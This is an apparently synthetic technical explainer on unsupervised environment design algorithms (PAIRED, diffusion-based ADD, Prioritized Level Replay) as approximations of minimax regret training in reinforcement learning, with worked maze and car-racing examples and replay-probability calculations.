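# Unsupervised environment design algorithms as practical approximations of minimax regret training

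## Minimax regret as a training objective

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Minimax regret training seeks a policy that minimizes the largest regret, or shortfall from the best achievable result, across every situation it could face. Ordinary training instead seeks a high average reward over a fixed collection of practice situations. Nobody can compute a minimax regret policy directly for problems of realistic size, so researchers use a family of algorithms called unsupervised environment design (UED), which keep changing the practice situations to give the learner ones where its estimated regret is large. The exact objective has attractive guarantees, and how far they still apply to the approximations is partly a mathematical question and partly an experimental one.

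### Levels, policies and return

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent receives an observation and takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state and gives a reward. The agent's policy, π, is its rule for choosing an action from what it has observed so far. The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode, usually with a discount factor γ slightly below 1 that shrinks later rewards. The expected return is the average return over all the chance events in an episode. When the agent observes only part of the state, the standard mathematical description is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of the possible actions, observations and states, the rules by which actions change the state and states produce observations, the reward function, and γ.

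A POMDP describes a single environment, but designers usually have a range of environments in mind. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, therefore define an underspecified POMDP, which adds a set Θ of free parameters to the rule for how the state changes. A complete setting of these parameters, called a level and written θ, yields an ordinary POMDP. The parameters can vary from step to step, as with a changing outside force on a simulated robot, but in many domains one setting lasts for the whole episode.

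Mazes are the usual example. The maze domain of Dennis and colleagues is a 15 × 15 grid whose outer ring is solid wall, which leaves 13 × 13 = 169 tiles to fill. A level consists of a start tile, a goal tile and up to 50 wall tiles. The agent observes only a 5 × 5 patch and the direction it is facing, so it has to explore and remember where it has been. If it reaches the goal at step M of an episode that lasts at most T steps, it receives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × (M/T); otherwise it receives 0. With T = 250, and ignoring discounting, the reward is 0.91 for reaching the goal after 25 steps and 0.55 after 125 steps.

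### Regret on one level, and over all of them

Write U(π, θ) for the expected return of policy π on level θ. The policy in training is the student. Its regret on a level is the best expected return that any policy could get there, minus its own:

Regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of U(π′, θ) − U(π, θ)

Suppose the fastest policy reaches the goal of a maze in 25 steps and earns a return of 0.91. A student that takes 125 steps earns 0.55, so its regret on that maze is 0.91 − 0.55 = 0.36. A student that never reaches the goal earns 0 and has a regret of 0.91. If walls seal off the goal, every policy earns 0 and has a regret of 0.

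A minimax regret policy is one that solves

min over π of [ max over θ of Regret(π, θ) ]

The inner maximum has the same value over single levels as over probability distributions of levels, because an average of regrets never exceeds the largest of them.

The comparison policy π′ can differ from level to level. On a given maze it can be a policy that happens to make exactly the right turns, whereas the student must use one policy for all mazes and sees only 25 tiles at a time. Even an ideal student will sometimes walk down a dead end. Irreducible regret is regret that no single policy can remove because the student cannot tell apart levels that demand different behaviour. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, exclude it from their main definitions by assuming that the policy observes the level itself. Under that assumption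 a single policy can be optimal on every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. In the partially observed maze, this minimum is generally above zero.

### Three rules for choosing under ignorance

Minimax regret is much older than reinforcement learning. Decision theorists use the term "complete ignorance" for situations where someone must choose an action but cannot assign probabilities to the possible states of the world. A designer who does not know which levels an agent will face after training is in much the same position. Dennis and colleagues match three ways of choosing training levels to three classical rules for decisions under complete ignorance.

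Domain randomisation draws levels from a fixed distribution, typically a uniform one, regardless of what the student can already do. It corresponds to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which is to treat all states as equally likely and maximise the average. Training against an adversary that lowers the student's return corresponds to the statistician Abraham Wald's maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst return is highest. Wald worked with losses, so the same rule is often called minimax. Training against an adversary that raises the student's regret corresponds to minimax regret.

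A small example from Dennis and colleagues, with two policies and two levels, distinguishes maximin from minimax regret. The last three columns follow from the others by arithmetic.

| | Return on θ₁ | Return on θ₂ | Average return | Worst return | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Policy B | 100 | −1 | 49.5 | −1 | 1 |

Maximin picks A, because A's worst case of 0 is better than B's worst case of −1. Minimax regret picks B, because B falls at most 1 short of the best possible result, while A can fall 100 short. Most people would also pick B, since A gives up a gain of 100 on θ₁ to avoid a loss of 1 on θ₂.

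The uniform average also picks B here, so distinguishing it from minimax regret takes another example. In a five-level game from the same paper, one policy earns 75 on every level. Each of five other policies earns 100 on four levels and 0 on the remaining one, which is different for each policy. Under a uniform distribution these five each average 80, so the averaging rule picks one of them despite its 0 on one level. Minimax regret picks the first policy, whose worst regret is 25, compared with 100 for each of the others. Reweighting the levels cannot make the averaging rule pick the first policy. Under any fixed distribution, the expected scores of the other five still have a mean of 80, so at least one of them is above 75.

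### Where the rule comes from, and a standing objection

Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951, in a review essay on Wald's book *Statistical Decision Functions*. According to *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023), he thought Wald's maximin criterion was unduly conservative. He called it "ultra-pessimistic" and complained that a person following it might never change what they do, however much relevant evidence they had. Manski's lecture slides, *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, give an example in which a planner knows the success rate of an existing treatment but not of a new one, and runs an experiment on the new one. Maximin assigns everybody to the existing treatment however well the experiment went, because the new treatment might still be worse. The minimax regret rule comes close to choosing the treatment with the higher observed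 success rate.

Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951), a RAND Corporation memorandum that became a book chapter in 1954, compared such criteria by their axioms. Bonanno (2021), in *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state*, credits Savage with introducing minimax regret and lists axiomatisations of it, the earliest by Milnor. In a game against nature, nature picks the state and has no stake in the outcome, whereas adversarial training replaces nature with an algorithm that does have a stake.

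The best-known objection to minimax regret, which Herman Chernoff raised in 1954, is that adding an option can change the rule's choice even when the rule doesn't choose the new option. For example, if policy P earns 0.9 and 0.3 on two levels and policy Q earns 0.4 and 0.7, P's worst regret is 0.4 and Q's is 0.5, so the rule picks P. Adding a policy R that earns 0 and 0.95 raises the best achievable return on the second level to 0.95. P's worst regret becomes 0.65 and Q's stays at 0.5, so the rule switches to Q, although R has the highest worst regret of the three. Decision theorists call this a violation of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) finds it very widespread among regret-based rules.

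Opinions differ on how much this matters. Manski's *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) rejects it as grounds for dismissing the rule. Manski sees no virtue in the axiom for its own sake and points out that a unique minimax regret choice is always undominated, meaning no other option does at least as well in every state and better in some. In training, the menu of options is the set of policies that count as achievable, and a larger network or a longer memory extends it. Which policy counts as best can therefore depend on how strong a comparison the regret calculation uses.

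### Why the adversary should seek regret

In the maze, sealing off the goal guarantees a return of 0, the lowest possible, for any student. An adversary that picks levels to lower the student's return therefore has no reason to build any other kind of level. The student then gets a return of 0 whatever it does, so it can't learn anything from these levels.

Dennis and colleagues observed this in a second domain, a simulated hopping robot whose adversary applies twisting forces to its joints. They first capped those forces at a tenth of the robot's own strength, then raised the cap to full strength over 300 training iterations. After that, the return-minimising adversary kept the robot's reward at zero until training ended. An adversary rewarded for regret kept the task feasible.

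On a sealed maze, the best achievable return and the student's return are both 0, so regret is 0 and the adversary gains nothing by building it. Regret is also 0 on a maze that the student already solves as fast as possible. It is positive only where the student does worse than some policy could. When the student fails a maze entirely, regret equals the best achievable return, which is higher for shorter routes (0.91 for 25 steps, 0.55 for 125). Dennis and colleagues point out that a regret-seeking adversary therefore does best with the easiest level that the student still fails.

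The two adversaries differ only when the best achievable return varies across levels. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret, although the two agree only in special cases. In one such case, the best achievable return is the same on every level, so regret is a constant minus the return and both rules pick the same policy. This would hold in a maze domain where every goal is reachable and arriving earns a fixed reward. Puppe and Schlag (2006) reach a related conclusion using axioms. Maximin is still the only rule that satisfies Milnor's axioms for it when the payoffs achievable in different states overlap, but if some states always yield lower payoffs than all the others, a rule can ignore those bad states without violating the axioms. A sealed maze is almost such a state, but not quite, because a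 bad enough policy also earns 0 on a solvable maze.

Dennis and colleagues also prove a positive result about minimax regret. Suppose every outcome counts as either a success or a failure, and the spread of rewards within each class is smaller than the gap between the worst success and the best failure. Suppose also that some policy succeeds on every level where success is possible. Then every minimax regret policy does so too. The proof takes two steps:

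- The policy that always succeeds where it can has a regret smaller than the gap on every level, because it and the best possible policy always land in the same class.
- A policy that fails on a solvable level has a regret at least as large as the gap there, so it cannot be a minimax regret policy.

Neither maximin nor uniform averaging has this property, as the two payoff examples show.

The theorem does not cover the maze's reward function, which fails the condition on rewards. A success earns anything from 0.1 to nearly 1 and a failure earns 0, so the spread among successes is about 0.9, while the gap between the worst success and a failure is only 0.1. A student that needs 240 steps for a 25-step maze has a regret of about 0.77, more than the 0.55 it would have for failing a 125-step maze altogether. If a student had to choose between these outcomes, failing the longer maze would be the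 better choice under minimax regret. A flat reward for reaching the goal would restore the guarantee.

### Training as a game

Dennis and colleagues describe each decision rule as a map from the student's current policy to a distribution over training levels. The rule ranks policies by their expected return, each on its own distribution. For domain randomisation, the distribution is the same for every policy. For maximin, it is the level on which the policy earns least. For minimax regret, using only the level on which the policy has the highest regret can give the wrong ranking. In the two-level table, A's highest-regret level is θ₁, where A earns 0, and B's is θ₂, where B earns −1, so comparing those returns would wrongly put A ahead. To rank policies correctly, the paper's construction has to mix the highest-regret level with a baseline distribution, in proportions that depend on the policy.

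Practical algorithms set up a game in which a student picks a policy, an adversary picks levels, and the adversary's payoff is the student's regret. Once the adversary's distribution of levels is fixed, the best achievable return does not depend on the student's policy. The student therefore lowers its regret by raising its return, and can learn from ordinary reward. The adversary needs the regret itself, because it has to compare levels with different best returns.

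A player's strategy is a best response if it does at least as well as any other, given what the other players are doing. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response. When one side's gain is the other's loss, as with regret here, the student's equilibrium strategy minimises its worst-case regret by the minimax theorem, under mild conditions such as finitely many options and freedom to randomise. The equilibrium theorems about UED algorithms rely on this result.

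In the two-level table, if the student plays B, the adversary's best response is θ₂, where B has regret 1. The student's best response to θ₂ is A, which has no regret there. The adversary then moves to θ₁, where A has regret 100, and the student goes back to B, restarting the cycle. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, but there is an equilibrium in random choices. The student plays A with probability 1/101 and B otherwise, and the adversary picks θ₁ with probability 1/101 and θ₂ otherwise. Expected regret is then 100/101, and neither side can improve on that by switching. The student's worst-case expected regret is slightly lower than the 1 it gets from always playing B. Two players who keep making best responses to each other's latest move would never find this equilibrium, even though it has all the properties the theory promises.

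### Goal misgeneralisation

Interest in the objective began with robustness to hard mazes. A more recent reason for interest is goal misgeneralisation, which occurs when a policy stays capable in new situations but acts as if it had a different goal from the intended one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues illustrate it with a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. In training, the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so going to the corner earns almost the same reward as going to the cheese. A mouse that has learned the corner as a proxy goal will still find its way there when the cheese is somewhere else.

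Averaging over training levels barely penalises this mistake. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in one training maze out of a thousand. Then always running to the corner lowers average return by at most 0.001, which may be too little for training to correct. On the rare maze, however, the regret can be close to 1. A maze of that kind is a distinguishing level, one on which some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal does badly on the intended goal. An adversary trained to maximise regret is rewarded for moving the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learns to follow the cheese. It does not need to know the proxy goal in advance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that distinguishing levels are available for training and that the reward function is correct on them. The second assumption may fail, because a designer is most likely to have written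 the reward function badly for unusual cases like these.

### What an algorithm has to approximate

Computing a minimax regret policy takes three ingredients, and outside toy problems none of them is available exactly.

Regret on a level is the best achievable return minus the student's return, so computing it requires knowing the best achievable return. In a fully known maze, a shortest-path search can find this value, and a solver of this kind is called an oracle. Most domains have no oracle, so an algorithm must estimate the value from play, for instance from the results of a second agent (as in PAIRED) or from the student's own record. Underestimates are especially harmful because they make a hard but solvable maze look the same as an unsolvable one, so the adversary doesn't choose it.

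Minimax regret training requires searching all of Θ for the worst level. Even the small grid above allows more than 10⁴⁷ arrangements of start, goal and walls, and the worst one changes as the student learns. PAIRED trains a generator to build high-regret levels, while Prioritized Level Replay and its successors, robust PLR and ACCEL, keep a buffer of past levels and select or edit the highest-scoring ones. Each method examines a tiny fraction of the levels, and the student never trains on those it misses.

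The student cannot reach its best response either. It is a neural network that takes small gradient steps on limited batches of episodes, and the adversary usually changes the levels long before the student has learned to do as well as it could on the current ones. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that learning with several agents at once may not converge, and their theorem about PAIRED assumes that the players are already in equilibrium.

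## PAIRED: a learned level generator and a second agent

Dennis and colleagues introduced PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design) to approximate minimax regret training with neural networks. A second agent, the antagonist, trains alongside the student, and its return serves as an estimate of the best achievable return. A third network, the adversary, learns to build levels where the antagonist does well and the student does badly. All three start from random behaviour and train at the same time, so each has to keep adapting to changes in the other two.

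### One training iteration

In the maze domain, an iteration goes as follows:

1. The adversary builds a maze. Each of its actions picks one of the 169 tiles. The first action places the agent's start, the second places the goal, and each of the next 50 places a wall. Picking an occupied tile for a wall does nothing, so a maze can have fewer than 50 walls. The adversary sees the whole grid, the step number and a vector of random numbers, which lets it build different mazes on different occasions.
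2. The student and the antagonist each play the finished maze several times. They have the same network design and the same partial view.
3. The program subtracts the student's mean return from the antagonist's best return. The result is the regret estimate.
4. All three networks take a learning step with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The adversary's reward is the regret estimate, a single number that arrives after 52 placements.

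*Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021), which applies PAIRED to web pages, writes the estimate out for M attempts by each agent:

Estimated regret = max over i of Rᵢ(antagonist) − (1/M) × sum over m of Rₘ(student)

Using the antagonist's best attempt instead of its average makes a large difference. Suppose the antagonist reaches a goal in 25 steps on half of its attempts and never reaches it on the others. Its average return is about 0.46, although 0.91 is achievable. The best of four attempts is 0.91 with probability 15/16, which gives an expected value of about 0.85. Moves in a maze have no random effects, so some policy could always repeat any return the antagonist gets once, and its best attempt never overstates what is achievable. In an environment with chance events, the best attempt may have been lucky, and the estimate can then exceed the true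 regret.

### Which levels earn the adversary most

With the usual maze reward and a limit of 250 steps, the estimate works out as follows for five mazes.

| Maze | Antagonist's best return | Student's mean return | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal sealed off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short; antagonist takes 25 steps, student 30 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| Short; antagonist takes 25 steps, student fails | 0.91 | 0 | 0.91 |
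| Long; antagonist takes 200 steps, student fails | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Long but solvable; both fail | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As with exact regret, the adversary gets the most reward from the short maze that the student fails. Once the student has learned short mazes, they give the adversary almost no reward, so it has to build longer ones. In five training runs by Dennis and colleagues, PAIRED's mazes began with few walls and short routes, then gained more walls and longer routes as the agents improved. The students also learned to solve increasingly long routes, which became longer than those solved by students trained with domain randomisation or a return-minimising adversary.

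In the last row, the antagonist's failure hides the student's true regret, so the adversary gets no reward for the maze. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* states more generally that if the adversary and antagonist fail to coordinate, PAIRED minimises regret only relative to the antagonist's policy. PAIRED's equilibrium theorem assumes that these two players jointly best-respond to the student.

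### Choices that depart from the clean game

The published pseudocode rewards the antagonist with the regret estimate and the student with its negative. In the experiments, Dennis and colleagues also tried giving both agents the ordinary maze reward. In principle the regret-based reward and the maze reward favour the same behaviour, but the regret-based reward is noisier because it also depends on the other agent's results, which vary between attempts for reasons the learner can't observe.

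Training the agents on regret posed a second difficulty. If an agent reaches the goal in 125 steps, it earns 0.55, but if the other agent's best return is 0.91, the first agent's regret-based reward is −0.36. A negative reward on arrival would discourage the agent from reaching the goal at all. Dennis and colleagues therefore subtracted 0.91/250 at every step instead. The same agent then loses 0.455 over its 125 steps and keeps a reward of about 0.10, while an agent that never arrives loses the full 0.91. This reward is no longer exactly regret, because the total subtracted depends on how long the episode lasts, and it adds to the incentive to finish quickly.

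Neither option was clearly better. Ordinary reward led to longer paths in the mazes that agents solved, but the PAIRED agents in the transfer tests had trained on regret. The adversaries in the two sets of experiments also differed in network size and in how strongly training encouraged varied actions. The results on complexity and transfer therefore come from different versions of PAIRED.

Both versions clip the regret estimate at zero. True regret is never negative, but the estimate is negative whenever the student does better than the antagonist. With clipping, the adversary gets zero reward for such a maze, the same as for a sealed one. Dennis and colleagues expected clipping to make the signal less noisy. The game is also no longer strictly zero-sum, because the student can increase its return on such a maze without reducing the adversary's reward.

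The results depended heavily on how the adversary builds mazes. Dennis and colleagues tried a second scheme in which the adversary goes through all 169 tiles in order and places the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing on each. This scheme can produce any number of walls, but the average solved path length was only about 2, compared with about 15 for the scheme described above. They suggest that an untrained adversary using the second scheme is more likely to build impossible mazes, which give the agents nothing to learn and the adversary no regret signal to learn from.

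Another possible cause is where the agent and goal end up. In the second scheme, placing either one again moves it to the current tile, so an untrained adversary will usually leave both among the last few tiles of the grid, close together. Wall density can't explain the difference, because the second scheme produces about 42 walls if the four actions are equally likely, and the first produces about 43 with random tiles. Whatever the cause, an adversary that learns from regret can only improve if its early, random levels sometimes produce regret.

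### Populations and flexible antagonists

An antagonist that gets stuck and stops learning limits the levels the adversary can usefully build. To guard against this, Dennis and colleagues tried replacing the fixed pair of agents with a population. Each agent plays a level once, and the regret estimate is the best return in the population minus the population's mean. This version also uses several adversaries and picks one at random for each episode. Flexible PAIRED, a version that requires less compute, has one adversary and two agents, and treats whichever agent does better on a level as the antagonist.

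Both variants built less complex mazes than the original and transferred less well, although they still solved some hard test mazes that defeated domain randomisation. Dennis and colleagues attribute this to a loss of coordination, as the adversary no longer has a fixed partner. With two agents, the adversary's reward is the larger return minus the mean, which equals half the absolute difference between the returns. If one agent earns 0.91 and the other 0, the adversary receives 0.455 regardless of which one failed. It therefore has an incentive to find levels on which the two agents differ, but none to find the weaknesses of one particular student.

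Chung, Lee and colleagues (2024) write in *Adversarial Environment Design via Regret-Guided Diffusion Models* that the flexible estimate is known to improve methods with learned generators. They cite CLUTR, a PAIRED variant whose generator works in a compressed representation of levels. The PAIRED paper found the opposite, but only in a single maze domain, and Dennis and colleagues asked for tests in others.

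### The failure in car racing

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) tried PAIRED on a driving task. The adversary chooses 12 control points that define a smooth closed track. The student sees an overhead image of the track and controls steering, acceleration and braking. It earns 1,000 points for covering the whole track, divided equally among the track's segments, and loses 0.1 points per time step.

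PAIRED's tracks became simpler as training went on, and the student ended up driving badly even on easy ones. On 20 tracks modelled on Formula One circuits, its average return was about 26, while domain randomisation reached 341. (The paper prints an average of 19 for PAIRED, but its own figures for the 20 tracks average 26.)

The training curves in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) show that the student's average return stayed below the antagonist's throughout, and that track complexity fell sharply after about 2 million training steps. After 5 million steps, the student still couldn't drive simple round tracks that the antagonist handled easily, even though both agents used the same learning algorithm on the same tracks. Early in training, the adversary had found tracks that favoured the antagonist, and the student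 never caught up. The adversary could keep collecting reward from simple tracks, so its reward gave it no incentive to build harder ones.

The regret estimate was not obviously wrong here. If the antagonist can drive a round track and the student can't, the student's regret on that track is large, and a regret-maximising adversary should choose it. The objective relies on the student then learning to drive it. In the idealised game the student makes a best response, at worst by copying the antagonist, but a neural network trained on a narrow run of tracks may settle into a poor policy and stop improving. Students trained on random tracks showed that the task was learnable. Jiang and colleagues' remedy, REPAIRED, which adds replay of stored levels to PAIRED, raised the average return to 293, still below domain randomisation.

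### Entropy bonuses and copying the antagonist

In mazes, Mediratta and colleagues found a different problem, which they call entropy collapse. A policy's entropy measures how evenly it spreads probability over its actions. The adversary's entropy fell early in training, leaving it with a narrow set of designs, and in one maze setting its mazes became steadily emptier. The researchers blame how hard the adversary's learning problem is, since it makes dozens of decisions before it gets any reward and the agents that determine this reward keep changing.

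They tested three repairs. The first adds an entropy bonus to the training objectives of the adversary and both agents, which keeps their actions varied. The second is behavioural cloning, in which one agent learns to imitate another. At regular intervals, an extra loss term pulls the student's action probabilities towards the antagonist's in the situations the student visits. In the two-way version, the antagonist also imitates the student. Cloning is a natural response to the car-racing failure, because a competent driver was already available to copy.

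The table shows the average return on the 20 Formula One tracks over 10 training runs. It also shows the average success rate on 12 test mazes over 5 runs, after training on mazes with 25 wall placements. For comparison, it includes Robust PLR, which replays high-scoring random levels and has no learned generator.

| Method | Car racing: return | Mazes: share solved |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 26 | 0.24 |
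| One-way cloning | 129 | 0.18 |
| Two-way cloning | 220 | 0.18 |
| Entropy bonus | 498 | 0.45 |
| Entropy bonus and one-way cloning | 386 | 0.59 |
| Entropy bonus and two-way cloning | 641 | 0.39 |
| Robust PLR | 531 | 0.64 |

The entropy bonus helped in both domains, but the effect of cloning was much less consistent. Two-way cloning with an entropy bonus gave the best driving, but in mazes it did worse than the bonus alone. One-way cloning had the reverse pattern. Mediratta and colleagues suggest that in the mazes the two agents were already about equally good, so the antagonist had little to gain from copying the student. Someone applying PAIRED to a new domain would have to try several variants to find out which works. The scores may also be slightly too high, because three of the test tracks and three of the test mazes had already been used to choose the settings.

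The size of the entropy effect implies that PAIRED's earlier failures came at least partly from tuning and not from the idea of a learned adversary. The version that Mediratta and colleagues set out to repair followed the settings of Jiang and colleagues, which included no entropy bonus. The adversary in the original PAIRED transfer experiments did have one, with a coefficient of 0.1, the same value that Mediratta and colleagues chose for their car-racing adversary.

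The third repair replaces the adversary's reinforcement learning with the random level editor from ACCEL, which makes small changes to stored levels. The antagonist-based regret estimate decides which levels to keep and edit. In mazes with up to 60 wall placements, this version did worse than PAIRED with an entropy bonus. For a simulated two-legged walker, it did better than plain PAIRED but worse than ACCEL itself, which scores levels by the student's prediction errors. ACCEL also did much better than this version on three validation levels in the mazes. Because both methods used the same editor, Mediratta and colleagues conclude that ACCEL's score picks better training levels than the gap between two agents. An antagonist is an intuitive stand-in for the best achievable return, but training one takes a lot of compute and, on this evidence, it is not the most useful stand-in.

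### Diffusion models as level generators

Chung and colleagues' method, ADD, generates levels with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, which turns random noise into a sample in many small steps. ADD has no antagonist and doesn't train the generator by reinforcement learning.

They first change the objective. Instead of looking for the single worst level, their adversary chooses a probability distribution Λ over levels that maximises

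expected regret under Λ + (1/ω) × entropy of Λ

where ω is a positive constant. The best distribution gives each level a probability proportional to exp(ω × regret). With ω = 5, for example, a maze with regret 0.91 is about 23 times as likely as one with regret 0.28. With ω = 1 it is only about twice as likely. As ω grows, the distribution concentrates on the worst levels and the objective approaches ordinary minimax regret. Chung and colleagues point out that PAIRED with an entropy bonus, and replay methods that sample levels in proportion to their scores, already do something similar.

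The added variety reduces robustness by a bounded amount. For any student, the maximum of the new objective equals (1/ω) × ln(sum over θ of exp(ω × regret)). This lies between the student's largest regret and that regret plus ln|Θ|/ω, where |Θ| is the number of levels. A student that minimises the new objective therefore has a worst-case regret at most ln|Θ|/ω above the minimax value. For the 10⁴⁷ or more mazes in the grid domain, ln|Θ| is at least 108. Regret there can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if ω is above about 108. With smaller values of ω, the many mazes with low regret can outweigh the few with high regret.

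Before the student starts learning, the diffusion model trains on randomly generated levels, so without guidance it would produce similar ones. During the student's training, each noise-removal step also moves the level slightly in the direction that raises estimated regret. Finding that direction requires a regret estimate that changes smoothly with the level, which episode results don't provide. ADD therefore trains another network, the environment critic, to predict the distribution of the student's returns from the level's parameters. Estimated regret is the average of the top fraction α of predicted returns minus the average of all of them. As α shrinks, the first term approaches the student's best predicted return.

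ADD's estimate has no outside benchmark, so it can differ sharply from PAIRED's. If a student always fails a short maze that the antagonist can solve, PAIRED gives the maze the highest score in the table above, 0.91. An accurate critic would predict a return of 0 every time, so ADD's estimate would be 0. If the student succeeded on one attempt in ten, earning 0.91 each time, and α were 5%, ADD's estimate would be 0.91 − 0.09 = 0.82. ADD therefore favours levels that the student solves occasionally. This is probably good for steady learning, since the student has some success to build on, but it leaves out levels that the student always fails.

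Chung and colleagues report that ADD outperformed earlier UED methods on unseen mazes and on difficult terrain for the two-legged walker. The diffusion model needs no further training once the student starts, so ADD avoids the unstable learning of PAIRED's adversary. After training, the model can also generate levels of a chosen difficulty if it is steered towards a particular return instead of regret. *TRACED* (2025) proposes a different regret approximation and uses ADD as one of its baselines.

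Work on generators has not solved regret estimation. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2025) write in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that it is hard to tell with current methods which of a generator's many choices made a level useful, and that regret estimates fail to identify challenging levels. They expect these problems to be worst in domains where a small fraction of the possible levels requires a much more complex policy than the rest.

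## Prioritized Level Replay, robust PLR and ACCEL: selecting and editing levels

Another family of algorithms does without the learned generator that made PAIRED hard to train. Instead, a program creates levels at random, scores each one from the student's play, and keeps high-scoring levels in a buffer so that the student can practise on them again. The buffer requires no training. When the student replays a level it has mastered, that level's score falls and other levels immediately become more likely to come up, whereas PAIRED's generator can only change its designs gradually, over many learning steps.

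### Prioritized Level Replay

*Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) proposed the original PLR algorithm for simulators that build each level from a number called a seed. PLR doesn't need to control what the seed does, as long as the same seed always produces the same level. It replays a level by running a new episode on it with the current policy, whereas older replay methods in reinforcement learning reuse recordings of past episodes.

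Each episode goes as follows:

1. The program flips a weighted coin to choose between a new level and a replay. For a new level, it draws one at random that the student has never played. For a replay, it draws one from the buffer, favouring levels with high scores and levels that the student hasn't played for a long time.
2. The student plays the level and learns from the episode.
3. The program computes a score from the episode and stores it with the level, along with the current episode number.

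The replay probability depends on how many levels are available. In their main tests, on the 16 video games of the Procgen benchmark, Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel trained on 200 levels per game and set this probability to the share of those levels that the student had already played. It was a quarter once the student had played 50 levels, and every episode was a replay once it had played all 200. With an unlimited supply of levels, the replay probability is usually a constant, such as 0.5. According to *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), programs typically sample and score a batch of levels in parallel, although the pseudocode handles one at a time.

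The score comes from the student's value function, which predicts the return from the current situation. PPO needs these predictions anyway, so PLR can score levels without a second agent. The original score is the average size of the prediction errors during the episode. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel expected these errors to be largest on levels at the edge of the student's ability, where it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. On levels far beyond its ability, the student always fails and learns to predict this, so the errors are small. They described the score as an estimate of learning potential, not of regret.

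"Prioritized Level Replay" tests this reasoning in two grid-world domains whose levels fall into known difficulty classes. In one, the student must cross between one and four rooms. PLR had no access to the difficulty classes, but its replay probability still shifted from easier to harder levels during training. In the other domain, which has locked doors and hidden keys, no useful ordering appeared for roughly the first 4,000 updates in the plotted run.

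### The replay probabilities

Three quantities determine how likely a replay is to use level i. Its rank is its position when the program sorts all stored levels from the highest score to the lowest. Its staleness is the number of episodes since the student last played it, c − Cᵢ, where c is the current episode number and Cᵢ is the one stored with the level. The staleness weight ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much staleness counts compared with score:

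Replay probabilityᵢ = (1 − ρ) × score shareᵢ + ρ × staleness shareᵢ

Score shareᵢ = (1/rankᵢ)^(1/β) / sum over j of (1/rankⱼ)^(1/β)

Staleness shareᵢ = (c − Cᵢ) / sum over j of (c − Cⱼ)

The temperature β controls how strongly the program favours the highest-ranked levels. For example, a buffer might hold three levels, with β = 1 and ρ = 0.3.

| Level | Score | 1/rank | Score share | Staleness | Staleness share | Replay probability |
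|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1 | 0.55 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.4 | 1/2 | 0.27 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.1 | 1/3 | 0.18 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.28 |

Level A's replay probability is 0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.10 ≈ 0.41. Level C has an eighth of A's score but about two thirds of its replay probability, mostly because the student hasn't played it for 50 episodes. Its score is based on how the student performed then and may now be wrong, but replaying the level updates it. On Procgen, Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel found that only mixtures of score and staleness did better than choosing levels uniformly at random. Using scores alone (ρ = 0) or staleness alone (ρ = 1) did considerably worse.

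Because the formula uses ranks, only the order of the scores matters. Level A would be no more likely to be chosen if its score were 8 instead of 0.8. This limits the effect of a few extreme scores on training, but it also ignores how much the scores differ. The main alternative, proportional priority, uses the score itself in place of 1/rank and would give the three levels score shares of 0.62, 0.31 and 0.08.

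The temperature is usually below 1, which concentrates replay on very few levels. The maze experiments of Jiang and colleagues, published a year after the original algorithm, used rank priority with β = 0.3, ρ = 0.3 and room for 4,000 levels. With these settings, the top level gets about 61% of all replays while it ranks first. The top ten levels get about 70%, and the remaining 3,990 share the other 30%, almost entirely because of staleness.

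The original paper also tried a greedy rule, which gives the whole score share to the top level, and reports that it tended to do worse than rank priority. This is a little surprising, because at the preferred Procgen temperature of 0.1, rank priority already gives the top level 99.9% of the score share.

*Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) still uses the same replay formula, but adds a randomly chosen episode length to each new level.

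### Which levels stay in the buffer

The buffer has a fixed size when the supply of levels is unlimited. The program stores every new level until the buffer is full. After that, it compares each new level's score with the score of the stored level that has the lowest replay probability. If the new level scores higher, it replaces the stored level. Otherwise, the program discards the new level.

In the example above, level C has the lowest replay probability. A new level with a score of 0.3 would replace it, but one with a score of 0.05 would not.

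The level with the lowest replay probability may not have the lowest score. If the staleness values of levels A, B and C were 10, 10 and 80, their replay probabilities would be 0.41, 0.22 and 0.37, so B would be the candidate for removal. A new level with a score of 0.3 could not replace B, whose score is 0.4, so the program would discard the new level and keep C, whose score is only 0.1.

This matters more in a large buffer. Under the maze settings, staleness contributes more than score to the replay probability of a typical level ranked about 15th or lower. The candidate for removal is therefore usually a lower-ranked level that the student has just played, not the one with the lowest score. Under Jiang and colleagues' update rule, the buffer only roughly fits their description of it as holding the levels with the highest estimated learning potential.

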